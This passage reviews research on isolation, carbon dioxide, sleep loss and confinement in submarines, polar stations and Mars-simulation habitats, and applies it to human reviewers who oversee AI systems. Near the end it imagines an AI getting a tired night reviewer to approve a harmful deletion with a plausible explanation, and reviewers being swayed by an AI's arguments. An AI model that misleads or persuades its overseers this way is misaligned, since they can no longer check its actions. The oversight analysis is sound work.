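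Satish, Mendell and colleagues (2012), in *Is CO2 an Indoor Pollutant?*, reported a large effect. Their 22 participants, mostly students, spent two and a half hours at each of three carbon dioxide levels (600, 1,000 and 2,500 ppm) in one day. The order varied, and nobody told them which level they were breathing. The researchers added pure carbon dioxide and kept the ventilation constant so that other pollutants would not build up.

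At each level, participants took the Strategic Management Simulation, a computer test in which they respond to unfolding events by choosing actions from menus. The program produces nine scores, including initiative, use of information and strategy. These scores come closer to measuring judgment than anything the French researchers used, although the strategy score reflects how many strategic actions a person takes, not whether each one was wise.

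Six of the nine scores were significantly lower at 1,000 ppm than at 600. At 2,500 ppm, seven were between 44% and 94% lower, and the average strategy score fell from 27.2 to 1.7. Only "focused activity" rose, which Satish and colleagues took as a sign that people were concentrating on details and missing the larger picture. They admitted that some of the effects were so large "as to almost defy credibility" and called for others to repeat the study.

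In *Acute Exposure to Low-to-Moderate Carbon Dioxide Levels and Submariner Decision Making* (2018), Rodeheffer, Chabal and colleagues gave the same test to 36 male US submariners. They assigned 12 men each to air with 600, 2,500 or 15,000 ppm of carbon dioxide. The men breathed the air for 45 minutes and then took the 80-minute test. None of the nine scores differed significantly between the groups. The average strategy score was 16.6 at the lowest level and 16.0 at the highest.

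The study was small and compared different men with one another, whereas Satish and colleagues compared each person with himself or herself. It could easily have missed a loss of 10 or 20%, about what the students showed at 1,000 ppm, but it would probably have detected a collapse like theirs at 2,500 ppm.

| Study | Participants | Levels (ppm) | Time at each level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
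| Satish and colleagues | 22, mostly students | 600; 1,000; 2,500 | 2.5 hours | Most scores worse, especially at 2,500 |
| Rodeheffer and colleagues | 36 submariners, 12 per level | 600; 2,500; 15,000 | About 2 hours | No significant difference |

Submariners may have built up a tolerance to carbon dioxide over years of breathing it, and they are selected and trained to perform under strain. *Effects of acute exposures to carbon dioxide on decision making and cognition* (Scully, Basner and colleagues, 2019) provides a partial check on the idea of tolerance, because the 22 people who took the test resembled astronauts and were not submariners. Eight of the nine scores fell at 1,200 ppm, but at 2,500 and 5,000 ppm most matched or exceeded those at 600 ppm. It would be strange for a gas to impair decisions at 1,200 ppm and not at 5,000. Scully and colleagues suspect that differences between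 the groups studied, and unnoticed stresses, explain much of the disagreement between studies.

Training cannot fully explain the results either, because untrained people have also done well on other tests. In *Cognition, Economic Decision-Making, and Physiological Response to Indoor Carbon Dioxide*, Flagner, Meissner and colleagues (2024) placed 20 office workers one at a time in an airtight chamber for eight hours at 900 ppm of carbon dioxide and, on another day, at 3,000 ppm. They found no significant effect on attention, memory or planning, or on choices between gambles and between earlier and later payments. Of all these experiments, this one most resembles a reviewer's shift. Chen also reports no harm to mental performance in 69 students who spent 70 minutes at levels of up to 2,100 ppm.

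The test itself may be part of the problem. It is a commercial product, and Rodeheffer and colleagues point out that researchers cannot easily find out how it calculates scores. The NASA and submariner studies used the same test and did not find the steady decline that Satish and colleagues found, which makes it less likely that the test detects a weakness simpler tests miss.

Other pollutants could explain why people often do worse in stuffy rooms. Scully and colleagues describe experiments by Zhang's team in which students did worse when carbon dioxide from their breath built up along with other substances the body gives off. Pure carbon dioxide at the same concentrations had no such effect. Other pollutants do not explain the results of Satish and colleagues, who kept fresh air flowing throughout.

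ASHRAE's *Position Document on Indoor Carbon Dioxide* (2025), from an international society of heating and ventilation engineers, describes the evidence on ordinary indoor levels as inconsistent and not yet grounds for changing ventilation standards. Carbon dioxide alone now seems unlikely to have a large effect. Good ventilation in a secure room is still worthwhile because it also removes other pollutants.

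Most of these experiments lasted only hours. Rodeheffer and colleagues also describe a 1953 US Navy study in which 23 men spent 42 days aboard a submarine at 15,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, with nine days of testing before and after. Their problem-solving and alertness did not decline. The result is reassuring about long exposure, but it comes from one small group.

### What secrecy leaves out

Military secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from these patrols. Martin-Krumm and colleagues could not publish the dates of the patrol and do not make their data openly available. Richard (2026) writes in *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* that navies rarely assess crews psychologically during patrols. Missile submarines restrict radio transmissions to avoid detection, so researchers usually have to store data on board until the boat returns. The mission also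 takes priority over research. Trousselard and colleagues did not take the repeated melatonin samples that would have shown whether the men's body clocks were drifting, because the sampling would have taken too much of the crew's time.

The most serious gap is that neither French study reports how often men on watch missed a warning, misread an instrument or made a poor decision.

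## Simulated space missions in sealed habitats

In a sealed habitat, researchers can choose many of the conditions that they have to accept at a polar station or on a submarine. For the four-month SIRIUS-19 mission in Moscow, the organizers scheduled bright light from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. and regulated meals, work and contact with the outside, according to *Sleep structure and autonomic nervous system state during four months of isolation*. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* (Yuan, Custaud and colleagues, 2019) describes a mission in Shenzhen in which carbon dioxide stayed between 300 and 700 ppm and the four crew members could call their families for half an hour every 15 days. Researchers can also raise the workload, stage an emergency, or delay messages by several minutes to simulate communication with Mars.

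If a crew's mood worsens in a sealed habitat with ordinary air and regular light, altitude and polar darkness can't be the cause, as they might be at Concordia. But boredom, poor sleep, a difficult colleague or the burden of constant testing still could be, and these studies rarely have a control group.

### The six men of Mars-500

In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) followed the Mars-500 crew from June 2010 to November 2011. The crew was six men aged 27 to 38, three from Russia, two from western Europe and one from China. They worked five days a week on maintenance and experiments, with occasional simulated emergencies. Messages took longer to arrive between days 54 and 470. Around the halfway point, three of the men walked on a simulated Martian surface. All six stayed to the end,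 though they were free to quit.

Each man answered weekly questionnaires about his mood, symptoms of depression and conflicts. He also took a three-minute version of the psychomotor vigilance test, once in the morning and once in the evening, and wore a wrist sensor that recorded when he slept. Nobody missed a weekly test. The table shows the crew's average scores for each quarter of the mission, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

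| Score | Days 1–130 | Days 131–260 | Days 261–390 | Days 391–520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Confusion | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Stress | 12.4 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 14.9 |
| Workload | 43.2 | 33.4 | 30.3 | 32.0 |

Depression scores roughly doubled in the second half of the mission but remained very low. One man accounted for nearly all of the total, averaging 12.1 over the mission while the other five averaged 0.2. Three of those five reported no symptoms in 74 weeks. The rise in this crew's scores was highly statistically significant (P < 0.0001), but six men are too few to show that a typical crew would become more depressed. Basner and colleagues also found no sign of the third-quarter phenomenon in any of their measures.

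The rise in confusion is a little more interesting because confusion was also the only mood score to worsen significantly aboard *Le Téméraire*. Three of the six men accounted for almost all of the rise. The men's ratings of mental fatigue, on a separate scale, did not change over the mission. Both scores would probably have risen if thinking had become much harder for them. Neither score measures how well they reasoned.

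The men differed greatly, which the averages don't show. In the table below, a higher self-presentation score means that a man tended to describe himself more flatteringly on a questionnaire before the mission.

| Man | Depression | Tiredness | Stress | Self-presentation | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 81 | At night, with frequent daytime naps |
| B | 0 | 12.2 | 0.3 | 69 | Drifting cycle of about 25 hours |
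| C | 0 | 41.8 | 21.5 | 56 | No change |
| D | 0.4 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 56 | No change |
| E | 12.1 | 37.2 | 31.1 | 25 | Regular hours, but poor ratings |
| F | 0.5 | 42.3 | 31.5 | 81 | Worsening insomnia |

Crew member F found it harder and harder to fall asleep and averaged about six and a half hours a night. He produced 64% of the crew's lapses on the vigilance test and 48% of the false starts (button presses before the signal). A supervisor who looked only at the crew's average would have concluded that the team was well rested and alert.

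B went to sleep about an hour later each day, so his sleep time moved all the way around the clock every three and a half weeks. This happened even though the Mars-500 crew had clocks and a 24-hour routine, whereas on American submarines the watch schedule made such drift likely. Between them, A and B were asleep while the others were awake, or awake while the others slept, for a fifth of the mission. The man in the sealed residence, with no colleagues and no fixed duties, would have even less to keep his sleep regular.

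According to Basner and colleagues, only C and D showed neither disturbed behavior nor psychological distress. That assessment seems generous to C, whose self-rated tiredness was about the same as F's. A and B reported almost no stress or tiredness, but their sleep had diverged from everyone else's. The number of crew members, out of six, who coped well therefore depends on whether one relies on their answers or on their wrist sensor data.

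E's answers are especially hard to trust. He had by far the lowest self-presentation score, so he may have been the unhappiest man in the crew or just the one most willing to admit it. But F reported a lot of stress even though he tied with A for the highest self-presentation score, so willingness to complain can't fully explain the crew's answers.

Similar differences appeared in Shenzhen. Hostility and other negative feelings fell among the crew as a whole, but one of the four was clearly more stressed and anxious than the others and had higher blood cortisol. Yuan and colleagues reported no tests of statistical significance because the group was so small.

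In Mars-500, differences between the men mostly appeared early and then persisted. On average, these stable differences accounted for 55% of the variation in their answers. Basner and colleagues therefore suggest that a much shorter stay might reveal who is vulnerable. If so, a few weeks of trial seclusion would be a sensible precaution before anyone entered a residence for a year. However, F's insomnia kept getting worse, so a short trial could have made it look mild.

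### Conflict with mission control

The Mars-500 crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control, the outside team that directed their work, and eight with one another. Two crew members, identified as E and F, made 85% of the reports. The crew reported a conflict with mission control in only about one in eleven of their 444 weekly questionnaires. The actual number of conflicts may have been lower, because a crew member could report the same unresolved conflict for several weeks.

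The ratio is striking because the men spent all day with one another and dealt with the controllers only at a distance. One possible explanation is displacement, in which people turn tension within their group on outsiders. Suppose two crew members are angry with each other over a dirty kitchen but avoid an open quarrel because they have to eat together for another year. When mission control asks them to repeat a tedious inspection, both are furious. The controllers are a safer target, and the two men may sincerely believe that the inspection is the problem.

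Displacement is hard to test with conflict reports alone. A crew showing displacement would report few internal conflicts and many with outsiders, but so would a crew that got on well and had unreasonable controllers.

The simpler explanation is that the controllers annoyed the crew by assigning the work, staging the emergencies and answering late. The timing of the reports mostly supports this. The men reported 23 conflicts with mission control in the first half of the mission and 12 in the second. These counts apparently exclude the month of the simulated landing, when conflicts peaked. The men also rated their workload highest in the first quarter. According to Basner and colleagues, another study of the crew, by Shved's team, found that messages to mission control became more frequent and more critical around the landing.

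Delays alone explain the drop in conflict less well, because they affected about as many days after the landing as before it. The crew may have got used to the delays or stopped raising problems. Researchers use the term "psychological closing" for a crew's tendency to communicate less with the outside, discuss fewer subjects and favour certain contacts. A drop in conflict could therefore mean relations had improved or the crew had given up on the controllers.

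To show displacement, researchers would need to find that trouble inside a crew came first, using a measure that did not depend on anyone admitting it. Johannes, Sitev and colleagues (2015), in *Wireless Monitoring of Changes in Crew Relations during Long-Duration Mission Simulation*, tried such a measure in Mars-500. Twice a week the men carried sensors that detected one another within about five metres. Time together correlated moderately with the men's stated preferences for one another (0.35 to 0.55), but only when the researchers took the men's activities into account, for instance by looking at free time in the afternoon.

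The time the men spent together did not always match what they said about their conversations. After the mission, Basner's team asked each man to name the two people he had communicated with most, and nobody named A. But Johannes and colleagues, who used the same letters for the men, list A and D among the pairs who spent a relatively large amount of time together. D may have talked more with two others, or he and A may have shared a room without saying much.

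The simpler account seems more likely for Mars-500, although displacement could have contributed. The crew had trained together, which may also have kept conflict among them low. In an earlier Moscow simulation, SFINCSS-99, the groups did not know each other and had not trained together. One participant left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's celebration.

If a team of AI overseers resented their managers, the remedy would depend on the cause. If the managers were changing the rules too often, they could change them less often. If the resentment came from tension among the reviewers in the secure room, better rules would achieve little, and the managers would need to find out what was causing the tension. In either case the team might start to dismiss sound advice from outside, but the Mars-500 researchers did not test how well the crew used the advice they received.

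### Short missions and lost sleep

Nasrini, Hermosillo and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Performance During Confinement and Sleep Restriction*, tested more people over much shorter periods. Their 32 volunteers lived in crews of four in HERA, the NASA habitat in Houston. Four crews stayed for one week in 2014 and four for two weeks in 2015. On most days, the volunteers finished with ten short tests on a tablet, including tests of memory, attention, abstract reasoning, risk-taking and recognition of emotions in faces.

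The crews became faster on nine of the ten tests and did not become less accurate on any. They generally described themselves as happy and not bored or lonely. These results provide little evidence that a week or two of confinement harms thinking, but practice on the tests could have hidden some harm.

Astronauts, astronaut candidates and mission controllers took the same tests without going into a habitat, and with repetition they became more accurate on several of them where the HERA crews did not. The missions may therefore have cancelled out the crews' gains from practice. However, the comparison group used laptops and the HERA crews used tablets, so Nasrini and colleagues could not tell whether the mission or the device caused the difference.

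The vigilance test is less prone to this problem because people hardly improve at it with practice. The crews still became quicker and more accurate as the missions went on, most likely because they had begun sleeping slightly longer and feeling less tired.

The crews' risk scores on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task also rose, by about 0.04 standard deviations per session, or roughly half a standard deviation over a two-week mission. Confinement may have made the crews bolder, but they may also have learned from dozens of balloons that they could press the button more often than they had first thought. In that case, the higher scores would reflect better play. No comparison group played the same game at home, so either explanation is possible.

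Each crew also lost part or all of one night's sleep. In the one-week missions, people stayed up until about 3 a.m. and took the tests shortly before going to bed. They identified fewer emotions correctly but did not do significantly worse on any other test. In the two-week missions, people stayed awake all night and through the next day, for about 40 hours. They reacted more slowly and made more mistakes on the vigilance test. They were also slower at matching symbols to numbers and at a simple movement task, though their speed on both had partly recovered by the following evening.

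Losing a whole night of sleep did not significantly impair recognition of emotions, even though losing a few hours seemed to. The crews were different and took the tests at different times of night, which may explain the discrepancy. With only 16 people in each comparison, the impairment after losing a few hours could also be a fluke. Scores on the matrix puzzles, which test abstract reasoning, and on the balloon task did not change.

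The results therefore suggest most clearly that the night reviewer may miss signals or respond to them late. The steady puzzle scores are little reassurance, because a few minutes of puzzles are a poor test of how well she would read records for six hours. She would also have a whole roster of bad nights, whereas the HERA volunteers had only one.

### Support, stress and delayed messages

Later HERA missions lasted 45 days, and researchers changed a different condition in each series. Crews in 2017 and 2018 could sleep only five hours on weeknights and eight at weekends. Crews in 2019 and 2020 had less privacy for sleeping and using the toilet. Crews from 2021 to 2023 had to work more independently of mission control for part of each mission.

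*Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* (Bell, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) combined data from these 52 people with data from 12 people in two SIRIUS missions in Moscow, lasting four and eight months. Participants regularly rated how much support, such as advice, affection or practical help, they received from four sources: crewmates; family, friends and colleagues; the organization running the mission; and the public. Scores for each source could range from 6 to 42. The first HERA series did not separate the sources, so comparisons between them cover 44 people.

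Crewmates scored highest for support on average (34.7), followed by family, friends and colleagues (33.4), the organization (27.3) and the public (17.9). Support declined over time, and on the published trends a four-month mission would lower the score by about ten points for the public, four for family and friends, four for the organization and less than two for crewmates. Bell and colleagues describe all of these declines as significant, but the crewmates' decline is so small that it is probably compatible with no change.

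In the four-month SIRIUS mission, the crew felt less supported by family and friends over time and more supported by each other, as if crewmates had replaced people at home. This pattern was much less evident in the eight-month mission. That crew felt more supported by the organization around day 80, a few days after reporting a fault with the computer server used for psychological support. Bell and colleagues think the crew may have been pleased with how the controllers fixed it. If so, the episode fits the simpler account of conflict in Mars-500, in which crews respond to what controllers actually do.

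People who felt more supported by their crewmates reported less stress in the evening, about four points less on a 100-point scale for every ten extra points of support. There was no such link in the morning, and total support from all sources was unrelated to stress at either time. Support may reduce stress, but people who have had a bad day may also judge their crewmates more harshly. Bell and colleagues did not separately analyze support from family and friends in the same way, so they can't show that support from crewmates matters more.

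Stress fell very slightly as the missions went on. It was highest in the HERA series with restricted sleep and in the eight-month SIRIUS mission, which one of the six crew members left early. *Metabolomic signatures associated with muscle dysfunction during the SIRIUS-21 space analog mission* attributes the departure to an injury. Events like these are one reason to be careful about blaming high stress on a mission's length.

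The evidence on delayed messages is limited. The longest delay in these missions was five minutes each way, so crew members waited at least ten minutes for mission control to answer a question. When Bell and colleagues analyzed the four sources separately, each minute of delay was associated with a drop of 0.18 points in support, or about one point for the full five minutes. The estimate for overall support was almost the same size but not statistically significant. Delay had no clear relationship with evening stress. Family calls in the first two HERA series had no delay, which may have protected people from its worst effects.

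Crews who worked more independently did not differ significantly in support or evening stress from those in the previous HERA series. This is only a rough test of autonomy, because each series had only 16 people and the earlier crews had less privacy. Basner and colleagues suggest that more autonomy might reduce conflict with mission control. An AI overseer who can act without waiting for approval has less reason to resent outsiders, but they also lose a chance to catch her mistakes. Neither study measured whether delays or autonomy changed the quality of a crew's decisions.

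*Summary Results From the Assessment of Psychology in Extreme Environments* (Bell, Miller and colleagues, 2026) combines data from 121 people in 40 teams in a larger NASA dataset, including astronauts who spent 150 to 350 days in space. Nobody had clinically elevated depression. Positive feelings declined over time, as they did at Concordia and on *Le Triomphant*. Stress and negative feelings varied greatly between people and seemed to depend more on events than on time in isolation. Some of these people probably also took part in the social support study, so the two results are not fully independent.

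### A year in CHAPEA

NASA's longest simulations are part of CHAPEA (Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog). The second CHAPEA simulation ended on 31 October 2026, when four volunteers left a habitat in Houston after 378 days. Kluger (2026) reports in *Astronauts Just Finished a Year-Long Mars Habitat Simulation* that the habitat covers 1,700 square feet (about 160 square metres) and has a private sleeping room for each person. It has no windows. The crew grew plants, maintained equipment, operated a rover and a drone, and went on simulated Mars walks.

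Messages took up to 22 minutes each way, so getting an answer could take three quarters of an hour. Ross Elder, the commander, told Kluger that adding a thumbs-up symbol to a message could delay it by another four minutes. NASA also cut off all contact between the crew and Earth for two weeks in spring 2026 to imitate the period when Mars passes behind the Sun.

These conditions are closer to the man's year in the sealed residence than HERA's are, although he would have no crewmates. The crew also had practical work with visible results, while he would spend the year on a question that might never have a clear answer.

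As of early December 2026, NASA does not appear to have published behavioral results from either CHAPEA mission. The first ran from June 2023 to July 2024, and KBR, a NASA contractor, describes plans to track the crew's cognitive and behavioral functioning with surveys and tests. The April 2026 dataset seems to exclude the first crew, since its analog missions lasted no more than 240 days. According to Jspace News' *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (2026), NASA planned two weeks of evaluations and interviews after the second mission but gave no date for results.

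In NASA's *CHAPEA 2* (2026), Suzanne Bell, a CHAPEA investigator who also led the social support study, explained why a second crew was needed. The researchers wanted to see which trends from the first crew would recur, so that they would not design a Mars mission around one group's particular difficulties. Two crews allow a basic check, but they include only eight people in total.

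## Tests of decision-making during isolation

Isolated crews have taken many tests of speed, memory and attention, but few of decision-making. Rappaport and Corbally (2022), in *Neuroplasticity as a Foundation for Decision-Making in Space*, wrote that little is known about decision-making in space and that researchers define it in different ways. Some of the most direct evidence comes from a group at Sapienza University in Rome, which gave gambling and planning tasks to crews in Antarctica and Moscow, and to people at home during Italy's 2020 lockdown.

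### Known and unknown odds

The tasks differ in how much the player knows about the odds. *Exposure to Unsolvable Anagrams Impairs Performance on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Starcke, Agorku and Brand, 2017) describes a scale from certainty to complete ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but not the probabilities, so they have to learn from the results of their choices. Under complete ignorance, they don't know the possible outcomes.

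The Game of Dice Task tests decisions under risk. Before each throw of a die, the player bets on one number or on a group of two, three or four. In the standard version, the player can see the stakes throughout and work out what each bet is worth.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Amount won or lost | Average result per throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 1 in 6 | 1,000 | Loss of 667 |
| Two numbers | 1 in 3 | 500 | Loss of 167 |
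| Three numbers | 1 in 2 | 200 | 0 |
| Four numbers | 2 in 3 | 100 | Gain of 33 |

The four-number bet is the only one that makes money on average, and a loss doesn't change the odds. But someone who has just lost 1,000 may want to win it back at once by betting on a six.

Players start the Iowa Gambling Task without knowing the odds. A player might win on nine cards in a row from one deck, then draw a tenth that brings a penalty larger than all the winnings so far. The player must then decide whether this was bad luck or a sign that the deck loses money in the long run. Most healthy players move towards the better decks over the 100 cards, so by the second half they have some idea of the odds.

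In a Markov Decision Task, each choice affects which choice comes next. A common version works like a building with two doors and two rooms. The left door leads to room A 70% of the time and to room B 30% of the time, and the right door does the reverse. Each room contains two boxes, and the chance of finding money in each box changes gradually during the game. If a player takes the left door, lands in room B and finds money there, a player acting on habit takes the left door again because it paid last time, while one who plans ahead takes the right door because it is more likely to lead back to room B. Researchers can estimate from many such choices how much a person relies on habit or on planning.

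### Two Concordia crews and a Moscow mission

*Decision-making and stress in Isolated and Confined Environments* (Zivi, 2025), a conference abstract, reported results on all three tasks from two Concordia winter crews and the crew of an eight-month SIRIUS mission. Performance on the dice task remained stable. Performance on the other two tasks changed around the middle of isolation, when the Concordia crews learned differently and the SIRIUS crew shifted strategies. Stress measures at Concordia partly followed these changes.

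The Moscow mission, which the abstract calls SIRIUS-20, was almost certainly SIRIUS-21. *Extended Duration*, a NASA summary of the SIRIUS programme, lists SIRIUS-21 as the only completed eight-month mission. The European Space Agency's *European research for interplanetary isolation* (2021) describes PArADiGM, a study of the SIRIUS-21 crew's decisions, and Zivi's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a project of nearly the same name. Even if everyone in all three crews took part, the results cover fewer than 40 people.

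The abstract does not include sample sizes, effect sizes or statistical tests, or make clear whether people chose worse or just differently. A shift in strategy on the Markov task could mean that people planned less or that they had found an easier way to play.

The tasks themselves may partly explain the contrast between known and unknown odds. An engineer or scientist can work out the best dice bet in a minute and keep making it all winter, so the score has little room to fall. The card task changes more with repetition, because anyone who has played it before knows that some decks look good but lose over time. But practice alone would probably produce a steady trend, which would not easily explain a change that appeared in the middle and then faded. It is unclear from the abstract whether performance recovered.

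The two settings did not produce the same change, so the SIRIUS result does not replicate the Concordia result in a setting without darkness and altitude.

Zivi's group has also presented work on how residents of the high Arctic make decisions in summer and winter. But no full paper on the Arctic, Concordia or SIRIUS results appears in the curriculum vitae or in the publication list that accompanies Zivi's thesis, *The interplay between automatic and controlled processes*. Until a full paper is published, the finding is little more than a reason to run more tests.

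### The Italian lockdown

The same group's lockdown study, which Zivi, Sdoia and colleagues (2023) published as *Decision-Making and Risk-Propensity Changes*, is larger and available in full. The researchers recruited people online from 28 March 2020, almost three weeks after the strict lockdown began. Participants played the balloon and card tasks at home once a week for three weeks and again two weeks later. They started in three waves, a week apart, so that the researchers could separate the effect of time in lockdown from that of practice. Participants played a final round in September, four months after the lockdown ended.

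Up to 477 people took part during the lockdown. Their average age was 33, and more than two thirds were women. On average, they completed fewer than three sessions each. For the card task, the researchers had 402 results from the fourth week of lockdown and 200 from the eighth.

The main analysis, which allowed for practice, showed no significant change in card-task scores from week to week, but a second method, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data, showed a significant decline. In the balloon task, people pressed the button less as the lockdown went on, and this decline was significant with both methods.

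Using the two tasks together let Zivi and colleagues check whether lockdown had made people more reckless. If it had, people should have picked more cards from the high-paying decks, which lowers the card score, and inflated the balloons further, which raises the balloon score. Both scores fell, so the researchers suggest that people had become worse at learning from feedback. They propose that emotional flatness was responsible, because gut feelings normally help steer people away from bad decks. This flatness resembles the "psychological hibernation" that Sandal and colleagues described at Concordia. The lockdown study did not test whether emotional flatness was the cause, and if the weaker card result was due to chance, ordinary caution could explain the balloon scores.

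The researchers also divided the people who returned in September into two groups, according to how distressing they had found the lockdown. The more distressed group made worse choices in the card task (P = 0.045), but the difference was small, accounting for about 2.5% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. The size of the difference did not change significantly between the lockdown and September. Lockdown may have had a lasting effect on these people, or they may have done worse at the card task before it began. Nobody tested them before the lockdown, so the researchers could not tell which.

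On the balloon task, the more distressed group became more cautious only in September, after confinement had ended. Zivi and colleagues interpret this as a prolonged effect of lockdown. The timing would be strange for an effect of confinement, although people may take time to react to a bad experience.

Fear and disruption make the comparison with isolation even harder. Participants were living through an epidemic, and many had reason to worry about illness or money. Some shared a crowded flat with their family, so they were confined but not alone. The most direct measure of confinement was whether participants had left home during the day, but the models that best fitted the card and balloon scores did not include it. Those models also left out current stress and anxiety, so the study does not establish fear as the cause either. Supermarket staff, who faced the same epidemic but still went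 to work, would have been a useful comparison group.

Zivi and colleagues also describe a Scottish study by Ingram's team, which gave participants the card task five times over 13 weeks. Performance improved throughout, but only the first session took place under strict lockdown, so the improvement could have come from the easing of restrictions or from practice. The two studies make it seem unlikely that a few weeks at home cause a large decline in this kind of decision-making, but they provide little evidence about how an overseer would decide after a year in seclusion.

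### The wider record on thinking

Strangman and colleagues reviewed research on thinking in spaceflight and concluded that the evidence neither strongly supported nor refuted specific mental deficits on long flights in low Earth orbit. Spaceflight adds weightlessness and radiation to isolation, so their conclusion does not settle how isolation affects thinking on Earth.

An earlier summary, Strangman's *Review of Human Cognitive Performance in Spaceflight*, noted that performance often became more variable in flight, both between astronauts and within the same person. This could matter for oversight even if average performance stayed the same, because a reviewer who catches 95% of problems every shift is easier to plan around than one who catches 100% on Monday and 90% on Tuesday.

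Dev, Khader and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of astronauts, *Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions*. They gave 25 astronauts the same ten tests that Nasrini and colleagues used in HERA. The astronauts took them before launch, about a month into the flight, about a month before returning, and about 10 and 30 days after landing.

Early in the flight, astronauts were slower on tests of matching symbols to numbers, remembering recent patterns and vigilance. Their accuracy on these tests did not change significantly, and they showed no general decline. The slowdown on the memory test was large, roughly one standard deviation, and was still present a month after landing. A reviewer with a similar slowdown might need longer to compare a command with an earlier one, which would matter most if she had a quota to meet.

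In one of the two reasoning tests, the astronauts completed visual patterns. In the other, called abstract matching, they worked out an unstated rule for grouping objects. Average accuracy did not change significantly on either. On abstract matching, however, a fifth of the accuracy scores during and after the flight were at least 1.5 standard deviations below the pre-flight average, the highest proportion for accuracy on any test. Across all ten tests, 11.8% of scores were that low, which Dev and colleagues did not consider unusual for healthy people. The astronauts also got faster at abstract matching, so some may have sacrificed accuracy for speed.

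The astronauts also took fewer risks on the balloon task. Their scores fell by almost 0.9 standard deviations between the pre-flight and late-flight tests and remained low a month after landing. But risk scores rose in HERA, and Dev and colleagues also cite an increase in one astronaut who spent 340 days in space. Because the balloon task results go in both directions, they give no basis for predicting whether isolation will make an overseer bolder or more cautious.

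Tests like these can miss problems that appear at work. *Living on the edge* notes that astronauts may keep their scores up by trying harder, which leaves them with less in reserve. The paper also contrasts Western research, which relies on experiments, with a Russian analysis of mistakes that cosmonauts actually made. Nechaev's team counted departures from the required standard of work and found that the error rate varied mainly with adaptation to the flight, workload, and sleep and work schedules. A similar record of the night reviewer's mistakes would be more informative than a balloon score, if someone could establish which of her decisions were wrong.

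### From card decks to an AI's argument

The three tasks resemble some parts of an overseer's work. The dice task is like deciding which alerts to check when past records show how often each type is serious. The card task is like learning which warnings to trust in a new system, if somebody later tells the overseer what each one meant.

The Markov task has a less obvious counterpart in AI oversight. Suppose an AI takes a risky shortcut by skipping a backup and finishes the job without trouble. A reviewer acting on habit may approve the shortcut next time because it worked, while one who thinks ahead would consider what usually happens when someone skips a backup. If isolation did make people rely more on habit, the effect might appear in decisions like this.

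Judging whether an AI's argument is sound is a different problem from choosing cards in the Iowa Gambling Task. The reviewer has to find a false premise or notice that something is missing, and her reading of the argument brings no win or penalty. Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, describe the task as a widely used tool for assessing clinical populations. The task can show that someone keeps choosing a losing deck, but it does not test how well she reads an argument.

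A reviewer may not find out that an approval was wrong. For example, an AI system might ask the night reviewer at four in the morning for permission to delete some files, explaining that they are temporary copies. The explanation is plausible, so she approves the request, but one of the files is the only record of a change the system made the week before. Nothing breaks and nobody complains. When a similar request arrives later, she remembers that the last one caused no trouble and approves it more quickly.

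Suppose she approves 200 requests in a month and four of those approvals are serious mistakes. If a colleague rechecks a random 5% of the approvals, there is about an 81% chance that the colleague will see none of the four. In the card task, ten cards from a bad deck would have cost her 250 play dollars, but here she can finish the month with no sign that she made a mistake.

She does find out when she wrongly blocks a harmless request, because an engineer rings to complain about the delay. Most of the feedback she gets therefore encourages her to approve requests. Someone who learns quickly from feedback would do well on the card task, but could become too lenient sooner than a slow learner. So even if isolation weakens this kind of learning, as Zivi and colleagues suspect, it is hard to say whether her approvals would get better or worse.

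The task of the man in the sealed residence resembles these games even less. He is choosing what an AI should aim for and may not be able to list the possible consequences, so his decision falls close to complete ignorance on the scale Starcke and colleagues describe. The management simulation in the carbon dioxide experiments is somewhat more like his task.

A more relevant experiment would ask people to judge written arguments from an AI, some containing hidden errors, before, during and after several months of isolation. A control group would judge the same arguments at home. The researchers would have to withhold the answers until the end, because telling participants after each argument whether they were right would make this another test of learning from feedback.

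## Experiments on isolation and openness to persuasion

A night reviewer may have to decide whether to accept an AI's explanation when she has nobody to discuss it with. On a quiet shift, she might talk more with the AI than with any person. If isolation makes people easier to persuade, working this way could harm her judgment even if her attention and memory are fine.

Psychologists tested the idea in the 1950s and 1960s with sensory deprivation, a much harsher kind of isolation. The person lies alone in a dark, silent room, or wears goggles and listens to constant noise so that nothing distinct gets through. Leach (2016), in *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments*, describes a spectrum from isolation through solitary confinement to sensory deprivation, with less to perceive and fewer people to deal with at each step. The volunteers in these experiments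 were near the sensory deprivation end.

### Ghosts and telepathy at McGill

The best-known experiments took place at McGill University in Montreal under the psychologist Donald Hebb. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* gave a practical reason for them, that men who watch an unchanging radar screen for hours often miss things. The researchers kept another reason from the public. According to Williams (2019), in *On 'modified human agents'*, Canada's Defence Research Board paid for the work, which Hebb had proposed at a secret meeting about brainwashing, the supposed Soviet and Chinese methods of changing a prisoner's beliefs. Hebb suspected that people deprived of stimulation would be more open to new ideas.

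Students earned $20 a day to lie on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle. They wore translucent goggles that let in only diffuse light, and thick gloves under cardboard cuffs. A steady noise covered other sounds. They stayed for up to three days.

*Conceptual and Environmental Complexity as Factors in Attitude Change* (Suedfeld, 1963) describes W. H. Bexton's 1953 experiment on persuasion. Bexton played a recording of arguments for poltergeists, telekinesis and other paranormal phenomena to 14 isolated students and 17 controls who were not isolated. Nine of the isolated students asked to hear it again, compared with two of the controls, even though Bexton paid the controls extra for each repeat. Both groups moved towards belief in the paranormal, but the isolated students moved considerably further. They also rated the subject as more interesting and important.

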